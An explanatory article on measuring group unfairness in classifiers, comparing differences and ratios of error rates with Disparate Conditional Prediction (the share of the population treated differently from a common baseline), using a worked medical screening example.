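# Measuring group unfairness in classifiers: rate gaps compared with the share of people treated differently

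## Group error rates and the difference between a criterion and a measure

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes. It might sort loan applicants into likely payers and likely defaulters, or patients by whether they are at risk of diabetes. Many classifiers make mistakes more often for some groups of people than for others. British police forces, for instance, use face recognition software to compare images from CCTV, phones and doorbell cameras with a national database. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*, a report on that software found that, in a limited set of circumstances, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white subjects, 4% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects.

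Researchers in algorithmic fairness have not settled on how to summarize differences in a classifier's error rates between groups as a single number. Most audits subtract or divide the groups' rates. An alternative, Disparate Conditional Prediction (DCP), measures the share of the population that the classifier treats differently from a common baseline. Both approaches start from the same quantities.

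### A screening example

An audit of this kind needs three facts about each person: the group, the true label and the prediction. A group is everyone who shares one value of a protected attribute such as sex, race or state of residence. The true label is the person's actual class, and the prediction is the class the classifier assigns. *Disparate Conditional Prediction in Multiclass Classifiers* (Sabato, Treister and Yom-Tov, 2025) combines several attributes into one by treating every combination of their values as its own value. The choice of groups can matter a great deal. In the British report, the rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women.

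Suppose a classifier screens 10,000 people for a medical condition. Group A has 8,000 members, group B has 2,000, and half of each group has the condition. The classifier misses 20% of the people with the condition in group A and 40% in group B. It wrongly flags 10% of the people without the condition in group A and 20% in group B.

| Cell | People | Mass | Predicted to have it | Predicted not to have it | Rate of wrong predictions |
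| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A, has the condition | 4,000 | 40% | 3,200 | 800 | 20% (miss rate) |
| Group A, does not have it | 4,000 | 40% | 400 | 3,600 | 10% (false positive rate) |
| Group B, has the condition | 1,000 | 10% | 600 | 400 | 40% (miss rate) |
| Group B, does not have it | 1,000 | 10% | 200 | 800 | 20% (false positive rate) |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 100% | 4,400 | 5,600 | 18% (error) |

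A cell is the set of people who share both a group and a true label, and its mass is its share of the whole population. The miss rate, which most papers call the false negative rate, is the share of people with the condition whom the classifier predicts not to have it. The false positive rate is the share of people without the condition whom it predicts to have it. (Many papers work with the true positive rate, which is simply 100% minus the miss rate.)

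Error is the share of the whole population that the classifier predicts wrongly. Here that is 800 + 400 + 400 + 200 = 1,800 people out of 10,000, or 18%. Sabato and Yom-Tov (2026), in *Bounding the Fairness of a Classifier Using Population-Level Statistics*, write the same quantity as a weighted sum, in which each cell contributes its mass times its rate of wrong predictions:

error = 0.40 × 0.20 + 0.40 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.40 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.18

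Group size strongly affects that sum. The classifier is wrong about 30% of group B and 15% of group A, but group A accounts for 1,200 of the 1,800 mistakes because it is much larger.

A group confusion matrix leaves the masses out. For one group, it lists the probability of each prediction given each true label:

| True label | Group A: predicted to have it | Group A: predicted not to | Group B: predicted to have it | Group B: predicted not to |
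| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has the condition | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Does not have it | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Each row of a group's matrix sums to 1, so with two classes the miss rate and the false positive rate determine the whole matrix. Group B's matrix would be the same whether the group had twenty members or two million.

### Demographic parity and equalized odds

A criterion is a yes-or-no condition for fairness. Write G for the group, Y for the true label (1 for people with the condition, 0 for people without) and Ŷ for the prediction. Demographic parity is the criterion that every group receives each prediction at the same rate:

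P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

The vertical bar means "given". The screening classifier flags 3,600 of the 8,000 people in group A (45%) and 800 of the 2,000 in group B (40%), so it fails the criterion.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, pressed two objections to this criterion, both of which they credit to earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues. A lender could satisfy parity by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, so long as the percentages matched. And wherever the true outcome is more common in one group, parity rules out even a classifier that is always right. Their alternative, equalized odds, compares only people with the same true label:

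P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 0 and for y = 1

Equalized odds requires the groups to have equal false positive rates (y = 0) and equal miss rates (y = 1). The screening classifier meets neither requirement. A classifier that is always right satisfies equalized odds however the groups differ. But satisfying it is not evidence that a classifier is any good, because, as Hardt and colleagues point out, giving everybody the same prediction satisfies it trivially.

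Equalized odds does not generally imply demographic parity, although Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, the guide to an open-source toolkit for fairness audits, describes equalized odds as the stricter criterion. If 30% of one group and 70% of the other have a condition, a perfect classifier meets equalized odds but violates parity because it flags the two groups at those different rates. Equalized odds does imply parity when the condition is equally common in every group, as in the screening example, but even then parity does not imply equalized odds. Suppose the classifier in that example still caught 60% of the cases in group B but wrongly flagged 30% of the healthy people there. It would flag 45% of each group and so meet parity, but both error rates would still differ between the groups.

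*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) lists "disparate mistreatment" and "conditional procedure accuracy equality" as other names for equalized odds. It splits the criterion into predictive equality, which requires equal false positive rates across groups, and equal opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates and therefore equal miss rates.

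Both criteria depend only on how often each combination of group, true label and prediction occurs. Hardt and colleagues call such conditions "oblivious", because an auditor who has the classifier's outputs can check them without knowing the features it uses or how it uses them. Equalized odds also assumes that the recorded label is correct, and Fairlearn warns that this label can be a poor measurement of what it stands for.

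### More than two classes

A classifier with three or more classes can be wrong in more than one way. In an example from Sabato and colleagues, a doctor who mistakes a heart attack for an anxiety attack may deny the patient care, while one who mistakes it for a stroke may only delay the right care. If a classifier recognises 70% of heart attacks in each of two groups, but labels the rest as strokes in one group and as anxiety attacks in the other, it treats the groups differently even though their rates of correct diagnosis are equal.

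In *Blackbox Postprocessing for Multiclass Fairness*, Putzel and Lee (2022) extend equalized odds to more than two classes with a criterion they call term-by-term equality of odds. It requires every group to have the same confusion matrix, so P(Ŷ = z | Y = y, G = g) must be the same for every group g, for each true label y and each prediction z. With two classes, this is the original criterion. With k classes, each group's matrix has k(k − 1) rates that can vary freely, which is two for a binary classifier, six for three classes and ninety for ten. Demographic parity has fewer rates to match, since it only requires each of the k predictions to be equally frequent in every group.

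One weaker version of equalized odds compares only the diagonals of the matrices, which give the rate of correct prediction for each true label. Putzel and Lee think it may suffice where every outcome is a good one, as when a college sorts already admitted applicants into an honors program, a scholarship or ordinary entry. In the heart attack case, a classifier that ought to fail would satisfy it. Another version equalizes the rate of one chosen prediction and ignores the others. Sabato, Treister and Yom-Tov (2022), in *Fairness and Unfairness in Binary and Multiclass Classification*, reject that version because it gives one label a special status, and equalized odds provides no reason to do so. From here on, equalized odds means the strict version, with identical matrices.

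### From a verdict to a number

Exact equality is rare. A constant prediction always satisfies equalized odds, but achieving it can greatly reduce accuracy. Putzel and Lee saw this in simulations with three classes, where they adjusted a classifier's predictions to meet one of several fairness criteria. When they minimized plain error subject to the criterion, 30% of the solutions stopped predicting at least one of the classes. Giving rare cells as much weight as common ones nearly eliminated this problem but reduced overall accuracy further.

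Criteria also conflict. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites Alexandra Chouldechova's 2017 proof that, except under narrow conditions, several of them cannot all hold when the true outcome is more common in one group than in another. Chance also means that the rates an auditor estimates from a finite sample will almost never be exactly equal.

*Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025) compared error rates for Black and white defendants across several models that predict reoffending, and found a statistically significant violation of equalized odds in every one. Because every model failed this yes-or-no condition, the result could not help a court choose among them. The p-values would not settle the choice either, since a p-value depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the difference.

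Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, illustrate the difficulty with a toy example of ten loan applicants in three groups. In it, a false positive is a loan to someone who does not deserve it, and a miss is a refusal to someone who does.

| | Group 1 (2 people) | Group 2 (4 people) | Group 3 (4 people) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier 1, false positive rate | 0% | 67% | 0% |
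| Classifier 1, miss rate | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Classifier 2, false positive rate | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| Classifier 2, miss rate | 100% | 100% | 33% |

Both classifiers fail equalized odds. Classifier 1 is right about everyone in group 1 and wrong about three of the four people in group 2. Classifier 2 is wrong about everyone in group 1 and half the people in each other group. Classifier 2 makes more mistakes in total, six against four, but that total measures error, not unfairness, and it is not obvious which pattern is more unfair. Classifier 1 does meet demographic parity exactly, because it accepts half of each group. Designers face this kind of choice when every available classifier is imperfect, or when they must decide how much accuracy to trade for fairness.

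Ranking two classifiers by fairness requires a measure, which is a number for how far a classifier is from meeting a criterion. The usual vocabulary blurs the distinction between a criterion and a measure. Fairlearn, for example, uses "metric" both for demographic parity as a condition and for the score its software returns, where 0 means the condition holds. But many different scores are zero exactly when equalized odds holds, and they can rank the classifiers that violate it differently.

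The quickest way to get a measure of unfairness is to reuse a fairness criterion. Equalized odds requires error rates to be equal across groups, so the difference between two groups' rates can serve as a measure. *Superhuman Fairness* (Memarrast, Vu and Ziebart, 2023) states its criteria as equations and then turns violations into differences. An older guide, Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, likewise defines its "disparity metrics" by how far a predictor departs from a parity constraint. Critics call a measure ad hoc when its designers used a constraint, which a classifier either meets or doesn't, as a score without first stating what a value between the extremes would mean. In slides for a 2025 machine learning conference, Sabato and colleagues apply the term to most previous unfairness measures. Speicher and colleagues made a similar complaint in 2018, adding that many such scores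 ignore the relative sizes of the groups and that nobody had explained why.

The complaint is partly justified, because the criterion leaves choices open. Equalized odds for two groups consists of two equations, and they don't determine whether to add the two violations or report only the larger. Sabato and colleagues found both practices in the literature.

A measure is called principled when its developers start with a meaning or a set of requirements and then find a formula that fits. Sabato and Yom-Tov start with a meaning, the fraction of the population on which the classifier departs from its baseline behavior, and derive the formula for DCP from it. Speicher and colleagues start with requirements that any measure of unfairness should satisfy, and borrow indices from the economics of income inequality because those indices satisfy them.

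Both groups of critics were promoting their own measures, so the labels come from one side of the dispute. Researchers who report differences in rates don't regard them as makeshift. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses them because they "provide an interpretable summary of group-level disparities" and are standard in evaluations of binary classifiers. Interpretability is also the main virtue that Sabato and Yom-Tov see in DCP. A measure's origin doesn't determine how it behaves, since a score taken from a constraint might satisfy every reasonable requirement, and a carefully derived one can start from a meaning that few auditors want.

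## The case for differences and ratios of rates

A rate gap is the absolute difference in one rate between two groups, in percentage points. In the screening example, the gap is 20 points for miss rates and 10 points for false positive rates. Demographic parity compares selection rates, the share of each group that receives the positive prediction. These are 45% in group A and 40% in group B, a gap of 5 points. *Fairness-aware Classification* (2018) calls the gap in selection rates the "risk difference", and gives the example of the difference between male and female applicants in the probability of being classified as hired.

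Equalized odds involves two rates, so an auditor who wants a single number has to combine two gaps. Here S is the selection rate, F is the false positive rate and T is the true positive rate. The gap in T equals the gap in miss rates, 20 points. A letter alone stands for the rate in the whole population, and "abs" means absolute value.

| Measure | Formula | Screening example |
| --- | --- | --- |
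| Selection-rate gap | abs(S(A) − S(B)) | 5 points |
| Largest gap | the larger of abs(F(A) − F(B)) and abs(T(A) − T(B)) | 20 points |
| Sum over pairs of groups | abs(F(A) − F(B)) + abs(T(A) − T(B)), added up over every pair | 30 points |
| Signed average | ½[(F(B) − F(A)) + (T(B) − T(A))] | −5 points |
| Each group against the population | the largest abs(F(g) − F) or abs(T(g) − T) for any group g | 16 points |
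| Rate ratio | S(B) / S(A) | 0.89 |

All six numbers come from the same 10,000 predictions, and most researchers pick one formula. Memarrast and colleagues take the largest gap, which is also what Fairlearn's equalized odds difference returns by default. AIF360, an open-source toolkit that IBM developed, offers the signed average under the name "average odds difference". Donini, Oneto and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints*, use only the gap in true positive rates, because their criterion is equal opportunity. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, handle any number of groups and classes by limiting the largest gap over every pair of groups, every true label and every prediction. Sabato and colleagues construct the sum over pairs when they ask what measure would follow from earlier researchers' constraints.

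Recent theoretical work often compares each group with the whole population instead of with another group. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (Yang, Huang and Chang, 2025) does this for binary classifiers, and *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does it for any number of classes. This saves work, since ten groups need only ten comparisons instead of 45. But it also makes the gaps depend on group size, unlike comparisons between groups. In the screening example, the true positive rate for the whole population is 76%, which is 4 points below group A and 16 points above group B. It is closer to group A's rate because group A has four times as many members with the condition. If both groups had the same number of members with the condition, the population rate would be 70% and each group would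 be 10 points away from it, even though nobody's chance of a correct diagnosis had changed.

### Ratios

A rate ratio is one group's rate divided by another's. Calmon, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, measure how far the ratio of two rates p and q is from 1:

J(p, q) = |p/q − 1|

For the selection rates in the screening example, this gives 0.11 or 0.125, depending on which group's rate goes on top. In *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, Molina and Loiseau (2022) instead take the absolute value of the logarithm of the ratio, which is 0.12 in either order. Sabato and colleagues list Calmon and colleagues among those who use ratios, along with Alghamdi, Hsu and colleagues in *Beyond Adult and COMPAS*. The method in that paper makes a trained classifier fairer by multiplying its output probabilities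 by a correction factor.

Ratios have a second ambiguity that gaps lack. Group B's true positive rate is 0.75 times group A's, which may seem a modest difference, but its miss rate is twice group A's. Both ratios describe the same 1,000 sick people in group B, and the gap is 20 points for either rate. To resolve this, Yang and colleagues compute the ratio for a prediction and for its opposite, and report the lower one.

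The usual argument for a ratio is that the same gap can matter more when the rates are low. A fall from 90% to 89% in the share of applicants whom an employer hires is hardly noticeable, while a fall from 2% to 1% halves a group's chances. (The price is that a ratio has no upper limit and can explode when one rate is close to zero, whereas a gap between two rare outcomes can hardly be large.)

Employment law has used ratios for decades. In 1978 US federal agencies adopted guidelines on employee selection that contained what people now call the four-fifths rule, or 80% rule. An employer divides each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate, and the agencies generally regarded a result below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. An employer who hires 45% of male applicants and 40% of female applicants has a ratio of 0.89 and passes. If the rate for women is 35%, the ratio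 is 0.78, which is below the threshold. Calmon and colleagues point out that a legal definition like this one translates directly into a mathematical constraint. In their formula, a ratio of at least 0.8 between any two groups means that J never exceeds 0.25.

The federal government's interest in such ratios has since waned. In an April 2025 executive order, President Trump told agencies to deprioritize enforcement against disparate impact, the doctrine that a practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects even if nobody intended them. The order could not repeal the doctrine, which Congress wrote into employment law in 1991.

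New York City requires nearly the same calculation, but for public disclosure. Its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. The audit reports an impact ratio for each category of sex and of race or ethnicity, which is the category's selection rate divided by that of the category with the highest rate. The law sets no minimum ratio, so employers must disclose a low ratio, but it is not in itself a violation.

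Both the four-fifths rule and the impact ratio look only at selection rates, so they check for demographic parity and not for equalized odds.

### What a gap means

For a single gap in a yes-or-no prediction, probability theory gives a clear meaning to the values between the extremes.

The total variation distance between two probability distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that they give to each outcome. If a classifier flags a share p of one group and a share q of another, the distance is

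½(|p − q| + |(1 − p) − (1 − q)|) = |p − q|

which is just the rate gap. Total variation distance is also the smallest share of one group whose outcomes must change for its distribution to match the other's. It is easy to check this by counting. The screening classifier flags 800 of the 2,000 people in group B, and it would have to flag 900 to match group A's rate of 45%. Changing one prediction moves the count by one, so no repair can get by with fewer than 100 changes, and 100 people are 5% of group B. Lowering group A's rate instead would take 400 changes, which is 5% of group A.

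The same reasoning works within a cell, such as the 1,000 people in group B who have the condition. The classifier catches 600 of them. To match group A's 80%, it would have to catch another 200, or 20% of the cell, which equals the 20-point gap in miss rates.

So a gap is the share of a group, or of a cell, that the classifier would have to treat differently. The largest gap can still be read this way, at least for binary predictions, because it is a gap in one rate. Summing the gaps loses this meaning, because the 30 points in the table add 20% of one set of people to 10% of another, and with only two groups the total could reach 200 points. With more than two classes, the share of a cell that must change is half the sum of the gaps over all possible predictions. That share can be larger than any single gap.

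Those 200 people are 20% of the sick people in group B, but only 2% of the population. Someone in group B who wants to know how much worse her chances are needs the first figure, which does not depend on the size of her group. Molina and Loiseau object similarly to measures that weight each group's unfairness by its size. Such a measure "does not protect minorities", since it allows very high unfairness towards a tiny subgroup. Later in the same paper, however, they suggest that an algorithm that discriminates against one person in a thousand might count as fair "to an extent", and they define a second measure that ignores a small fraction of the worst cases.

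A gap can also show direction if it is calculated without the absolute value. T(B) − T(A) is −20 points, and the minus sign means that the classifier misses sick people in group B more often than in group A. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) defines its difference in true positive rates as a signed value. A share of the population has no sign, so an auditor who reports only a share has to say separately which group fared worse.

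Finally, gaps are easy to compute, since an auditor needs only four counts per group, a few divisions and a subtraction. The auditor can also explain the result to a judge or a hospital manager in one sentence.

### Gaps as constraints in training

Much of the popularity of gaps comes from people who build classifiers rather than people who audit them. A developer can look for the most accurate classifier whose gap is within some tolerance, say 2 percentage points, and then vary the tolerance to see how much accuracy is lost by requiring a smaller gap.

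Limits on differences and ratios of rates are mathematically convenient. Each rate is an average of the classifier's predictions over a fixed set of people, such as the healthy members of group B. A limit on the difference between two rates is therefore a linear condition on the predictions, and so is a requirement that one rate be at least 0.8 times another. Yang and colleagues prove this for both differences and ratios, and use it to derive the form of the most accurate classifier that meets the limit.

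Zhang and colleagues do the same for several classes, using differences. In their solution for demographic parity, a person with features x gets a score for each class i:

score of class i = η(i, x) + Σ λ(i, a) × (1 − p(a, x)/w(a)), summed over the groups a

Here η(i, x) is the probability that the person truly belongs to class i, p(a, x) is the probability that someone with these features belongs to group a, and w(a) is the group's share of the population. The training procedure sets the weights λ(i, a) just high enough to keep every gap within the tolerance. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score and doesn't need the person's group as an input. If a person's features carry no information about group membership, then p(a, x) equals w(a), the correction is zero, and the classifier predicts the most probable class.

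Wang and colleagues use the tolerance to estimate the best accuracy that any classifier could reach on a given population while keeping its gaps below that limit. They then check how close existing fairness methods come. On the standard tabular datasets, the best methods were already close to that accuracy, which suggests that developing more methods for the same data has diminishing returns. The methods became much less effective when the groups had different patterns of missing data.

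Rates are hard to constrain during training because they jump whenever a person's decision changes between no and yes, while the usual training algorithms need quantities that change smoothly. Donini and colleagues therefore constrain average scores instead. Their classifier gives each person a score, and a positive score means a yes. They require the average score of people who deserve a yes to be nearly the same in both groups. For a linear model, this is a single condition on the weights, which must give almost no importance to the direction that separates the average deserving members of the two groups. Their method beat the best existing ones on four of five datasets and was competitive on the fifth.

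The true gap can be larger than the substitute, but Donini and colleagues prove that it exceeds the substitute by at most an amount that depends on how far the scores differ, on average, from the yes-or-no decisions they produce. They report that this amount was small in their experiments, but it could be larger for other models or data. Zhang and colleagues blame the mismatch between substitutes and true gaps for the disappointing performance of many earlier training methods.

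Making any such number a target raises a more serious worry. *Cherry on the Cake* (Favier and Calders, 2024) describes a hypothetical college whose admissions model is more often right about the women it admits than about the men. The law requires equal precision, meaning that the same share of admitted students in each group must turn out to be good students. The college could lower the bar for women and admit the next-best candidates, but many of those would do well, so it would have to admit a lot of them before the precision fell far enough. It prefers to admit a handful of women who will clearly drop out, which equalizes precision with fewer extra admissions but is plainly awful.

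Favier and Calders define cherry-picking as passing over a stronger candidate for a weaker one from the same group. They prove that under a wide range of group fairness constraints, the best-performing model may have to cherry-pick, even if no one intends harm. But when the constraint is on gaps in selection rates or true positive rates, and performance is scored in a standard way, the best solution applies a different cutoff to each group and never needs to cherry-pick. Calmon and colleagues remove bias by altering the training data. Their procedure could have achieved perfect parity by replacing each person's record with a random one, so they also limit how much any record may change.

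This is a reason to be careful with fairness targets in general, but only a weak reason to prefer DCP to gaps. A developer who insists on perfect equalized odds gets the same classifier with either measure, because the largest gap and DCP are both zero exactly when that criterion holds.

### Cancellation

Unlike the other formulas, the signed average can hide unfairness because gaps of opposite sign cancel. Suppose a classifier is always right about group A and labels everyone in group B by coin toss. The false positive rate is 0% in group A and 50% in group B, a difference of +50 points. The true positive rate is 100% in group A and 50% in group B, a difference of −50 points. The signed average is therefore zero, the same as for a perfectly fair classifier, although the largest gap is 50 points.

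The two differences cancel because false positives and true positives are both positive predictions. A classifier that is worse for group B in both respects flags too many of B's healthy members and too few of its sick ones, so the differences have opposite signs. The signed average tracks whether the classifier flags one group more often than the other, given the true label. When half of each group has the condition, it equals the difference in selection rates, which is why the −5 points in the table matches the 5-point selection-rate gap. The signed average therefore falls to zero in the earlier variation on the screening example, where the classifier meets demographic parity by wrongly flagging more of group B's healthy members. A user who takes this number for a measure of equalized odds would conclude that the change had made the classifier fair, when it had only added 100 mistakes about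 group B.

Using miss rates instead of true positive rates in the average gives ½(10 + 20) = 15 points for the screening example, which seems sensible. But it gives zero for a classifier whose false positive rate is 10 points higher for group B and whose miss rate is 10 points lower, even though that classifier also treats the groups differently.

Signed differences from the whole population's rate are even worse, because their average, weighted by group size, is always zero. Group A has 4,000 people with the condition and a true positive rate 4 points above the population's, while group B has 1,000 people with the condition and a rate 16 points below it, so the weighted sum is 4,000 × 4 − 1,000 × 16 = 0.

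The remedy is to take absolute values before averaging. AIF360 also includes this version, which gives 15 points for the screening example and 50 for the coin toss. This version loses the direction of the differences, so an auditor who cares about direction should report the two signed differences instead of averaging them.

### Dependence on the threshold

Most classifiers produce a score between 0 and 1 first and turn it into a decision with a threshold. A gap in decisions describes one threshold only. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Retiring ΔDP*, attack the use of selection-rate gaps on this ground. (ΔDP is their symbol for such a gap.)

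One of their toy examples has four people. The two members of the first group have scores of 0.35 and 0.55, and the two members of the second have 0.45 and 0.65. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier says yes to one person in each group and the gap is zero. With a threshold of 0.6, it says yes to nobody in the first group and to half of the second, and the gap is 50 points. (The paper prints 0.67, but its own data give 0.5.)

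Some researchers avoid the threshold by comparing the groups' average scores. Han and colleagues show that this can fail too. In another of their examples, one group has six people who all score 0.5, while the other has four people who score 0.4 and one who scores 0.9. Both groups average 0.5, but a classifier with a threshold of 0.45 would accept everyone in the first group and only one of the five people in the second.

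This is cancellation again. A group's average score equals its selection rate averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, so the difference between two average scores is a signed average of the gaps at every threshold. In the example, the first group's selection rate is 80 points higher for thresholds between 0.4 and 0.5, and 20 points lower between 0.5 and 0.9. These gaps cancel exactly because 80 × 0.1 = 20 × 0.4.

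Han and colleagues propose two replacements. The simpler one, ABCC (the area between the groups' cumulative distribution curves), takes the absolute value of the gap at each threshold t and then averages:

ABCC = ∫₀¹ |S(A, t) − S(B, t)| dt

where S(A, t) is the share of group A that the classifier would select at threshold t. It comes to 0.10 for the four people and 0.16 for the eleven. ABCC is zero only if the gap is zero at every threshold, so a developer can't make it vanish by choosing a convenient cutoff.

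The other, ABPC, is the area between the two groups' probability density curves for the score. It runs from 0 to 2. Half of it is the total variation distance between the two groups' scores, which is the smallest share of one group whose scores would have to change to match the other group's distribution, so it can be read like a single gap, but for scores.

Both replacements have problems. Halving every score and threshold would halve ABCC without changing any decision. ABPC does not depend on the scale of the scores, but it gives a tiny difference in scores the same weight as a huge one. It also requires the auditor to estimate smooth curves from a sample, and its estimate converges more slowly than ABCC's as the sample grows.

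Han and colleagues' experiments show that the choice of measure can change the conclusion. On Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income, they compared an ordinary neural network with one trained under a fairness penalty. The penalty nearly eliminated the gap between men's and women's average scores, cutting it from 25.9 points to 1.3, but the gap in actual decisions fell only from 21.8 to 15.6 points. ABPC fell from 0.99 to 0.81, which means that about 40% of one group would still have needed a different score to match the other, compared with 49% before.

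How much this matters depends on whether the threshold will move. Han and colleagues mention colleges, where the number of places and applicants varies from year to year, and doctors, who may lower the threshold for a patient with a family history of the disease. An auditor of such a tool should look at the gap over the whole range of thresholds in use. New York's rules for scoring tools fix the cutoff at the median score of the whole sample, and the audit counts how many people in each category score above it. This makes audits comparable, but the median may be far from the cutoff that an employer applies. If a bank has used the same cutoff for years, however, the gap at that cutoff describes the decisions its customers receive, while ABCC would mix in many thresholds that the bank will never use. DCP depends on the threshold just as a gap does when an auditor computes it from the same yes-or-no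 decisions.

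## The case for counting the share of people treated differently

In the screening example, the classifier gets 18% of the whole population wrong, while the 20-point gap in miss rates is a share of one cell. Because the two percentages have different bases, an auditor can't sensibly add them or weigh one against the other.

Sabato and Yom-Tov (2020), in *Bounding the Fairness and Accuracy of Classifiers from Population Statistics*, wanted a measure of unfairness on the same scale as error. Just as error counts the people whom a classifier predicts wrongly, their measure counts those whom it treats differently from a common baseline. They needed the common scale because they were combining both quantities into one number, the discrepancy:

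discrepancy = β × unfairness + (1 − β) × error

An auditor sets the weight β, between 0 and 1, according to how costly unfair treatment is compared with a mistake.

The measure was first called "unfairness". Sabato and colleagues extended it to more than two classes in 2022 and introduced the name Disparate Conditional Prediction in 2025. The 2026 article by Sabato and Yom-Tov returns to two classes and the original name, and adds full proofs. The definition is the same throughout.

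### A baseline and departures from it

Sabato and Yom-Tov describe each cell as a mixture of two treatments. With probability 1 − η (the Greek letter eta), a person receives the baseline treatment, which is the same for everyone with that true label, whatever their group. With probability η, the person receives some other treatment, which can differ from cell to cell. For every prediction z,

b(z) = (1 − η) × a(z) + η × n(z)

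Here b(z) is the probability of prediction z in the cell, a(z) is its probability under the baseline, and n(z) is its probability under the other treatment, which the papers call a "nuisance" distribution.

Nobody observes this split. The classifier may apply a single formula to everyone, and the mixture is only a way of describing its results. Every cell has many such descriptions. For example, the classifier misses 400 of the 1,000 people in group B who have the condition, and the baseline is group A's miss rate of 20%. Perhaps 500 of the 1,000 receive the baseline treatment and the other 500 receive one that misses 60%, since 100 + 300 = 400. Or perhaps 750 receive the baseline treatment and the classifier misses all of the other 250, since 150 + 250 = 400. All 1,000 could also receive a treatment that misses 40%.

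DCP is the smallest total share that any such description puts outside the baseline:

DCP = the minimum of Σ mass(g, y) × η(g, y), summed over every group g and true label y

DCP is a minimum over both the baseline and the nuisance distributions, so it is the figure most favorable to the classifier. If DCP is 5%, any baseline used to account for the classifier's results leaves at least 5% of the population outside it. DCP is zero when all groups have the same confusion matrix, since that matrix can serve as the baseline. Otherwise it is positive, because no baseline fits every cell.

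### The smallest share for one cell

With two classes, a single number describes each cell, its rate of wrong predictions. Let a be this rate under the baseline, b the rate in the cell and n the rate under the nuisance distribution. Then b = (1 − η)a + ηn. Since n is a probability, it lies between 0 and 1, and therefore

(1 − η)a ≤ b ≤ (1 − η)a + η

If the cell's rate is below the baseline's, the left-hand inequality limits η, and dividing it by a gives η ≥ 1 − b/a. If the cell's rate is above the baseline's, the right-hand inequality limits η. Subtracting both sides from 1 gives 1 − b ≥ (1 − η)(1 − a), so η ≥ 1 − (1 − b)/(1 − a).

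It is always possible to reach these limits by making the nuisance distribution as extreme as possible. A treatment that is always right explains a low rate with the fewest people, and a treatment that is always wrong explains a high one. So the smallest possible share of the cell is:

| Cell's rate b and baseline rate a | η(a, b) |
| --- | --- |
| b is below a | 1 − b/a |
| b is above a | 1 − (1 − b)/(1 − a) |
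| b equals a | 0 |

With group A's rates as the baseline, η is 1 − 0.6/0.8 = 0.25 for the people in group B who have the condition, or 250 people. For the healthy people in group B, η is 1 − 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.111, or about 111 people.

When b is above a, η equals (b − a)/(1 − a), and when b is below a, it equals (a − b)/a. In both cases, η is the gap between the cell and the baseline divided by the largest gap possible in that direction, since a rate can rise from a only as far as 1 and fall only as far as 0. The divisor is at most 1, so η is never smaller than the gap.

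The share of a cell treated differently, η, is also not symmetric. A cell with a rate of 40% has an η of 0.25 when the baseline is 20%, but swapping the two rates gives an η of 0.5. In general, if two different rates add up to less than 100%, η is smaller when the lower rate is the baseline.

### Choosing the baseline

The baseline has a separate rate for each true label, so an auditor can find the best one for people with the condition and for healthy people independently. For people with the condition in the screening example, the number outside the baseline varies with the baseline miss rate as follows:

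| Baseline miss rate | Outside it in group A | Outside it in group B | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 800 | 400 | 1,200 |
| 20% (group A's rate) | 0 | 250 | 250 |
| 25% | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 30% | 1,333 | 143 | 1,476 |
| 40% (group B's rate) | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| 100% | 3,200 | 600 | 3,800 |

The total is lowest at group A's own rate and much higher at a compromise between the groups. The whole population's miss rate, 24%, would leave 877 people outside it, because neither group has that rate and group A is large.

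Sabato and Yom-Tov prove that the best baseline is always 0, 1 or one of the observed rates. For a fixed cell rate b, the graph of η(a, b) is concave, or curved like an arch, on each side of b. Between two neighboring observed rates, every group's graph is therefore concave, and so is the weighted sum of these graphs. A concave graph is lowest at one of its ends, so no rate between two neighboring observed rates can be better than both of them. The same holds between 0 and the lowest observed rate, and between the highest observed rate and 1. If a classifier is always right or always wrong about some cell, η for that cell jumps to 1 as soon as the baseline moves away from the cell's rate, but this adds no new candidates for the best baseline.

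An auditor who compares the fifty US states therefore has to try at most 52 baseline rates for each true label. In fact, 50 are enough, because moving the baseline from 0 up to the lowest observed rate, or from 1 down to the highest, brings it closer to every group's rate and never increases any group's η.

A baseline of 0 for both true labels describes a classifier that is never wrong. With this baseline, each cell's η is its rate of wrong predictions, and the total is the classifier's error. DCP is the minimum over all baselines, so it can never exceed the error.

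For the healthy people in the example, the total is 600 at a baseline of 0%, 111 at group A's 10%, 2,000 at group B's 20% and 4,400 at 100%. Group A's rate is again the best, and

DCP = 0.10 × 0.25 + 0.10 × 0.111 = 0.036

So about 3.6% of the population, or 361 people, fall outside the baseline.

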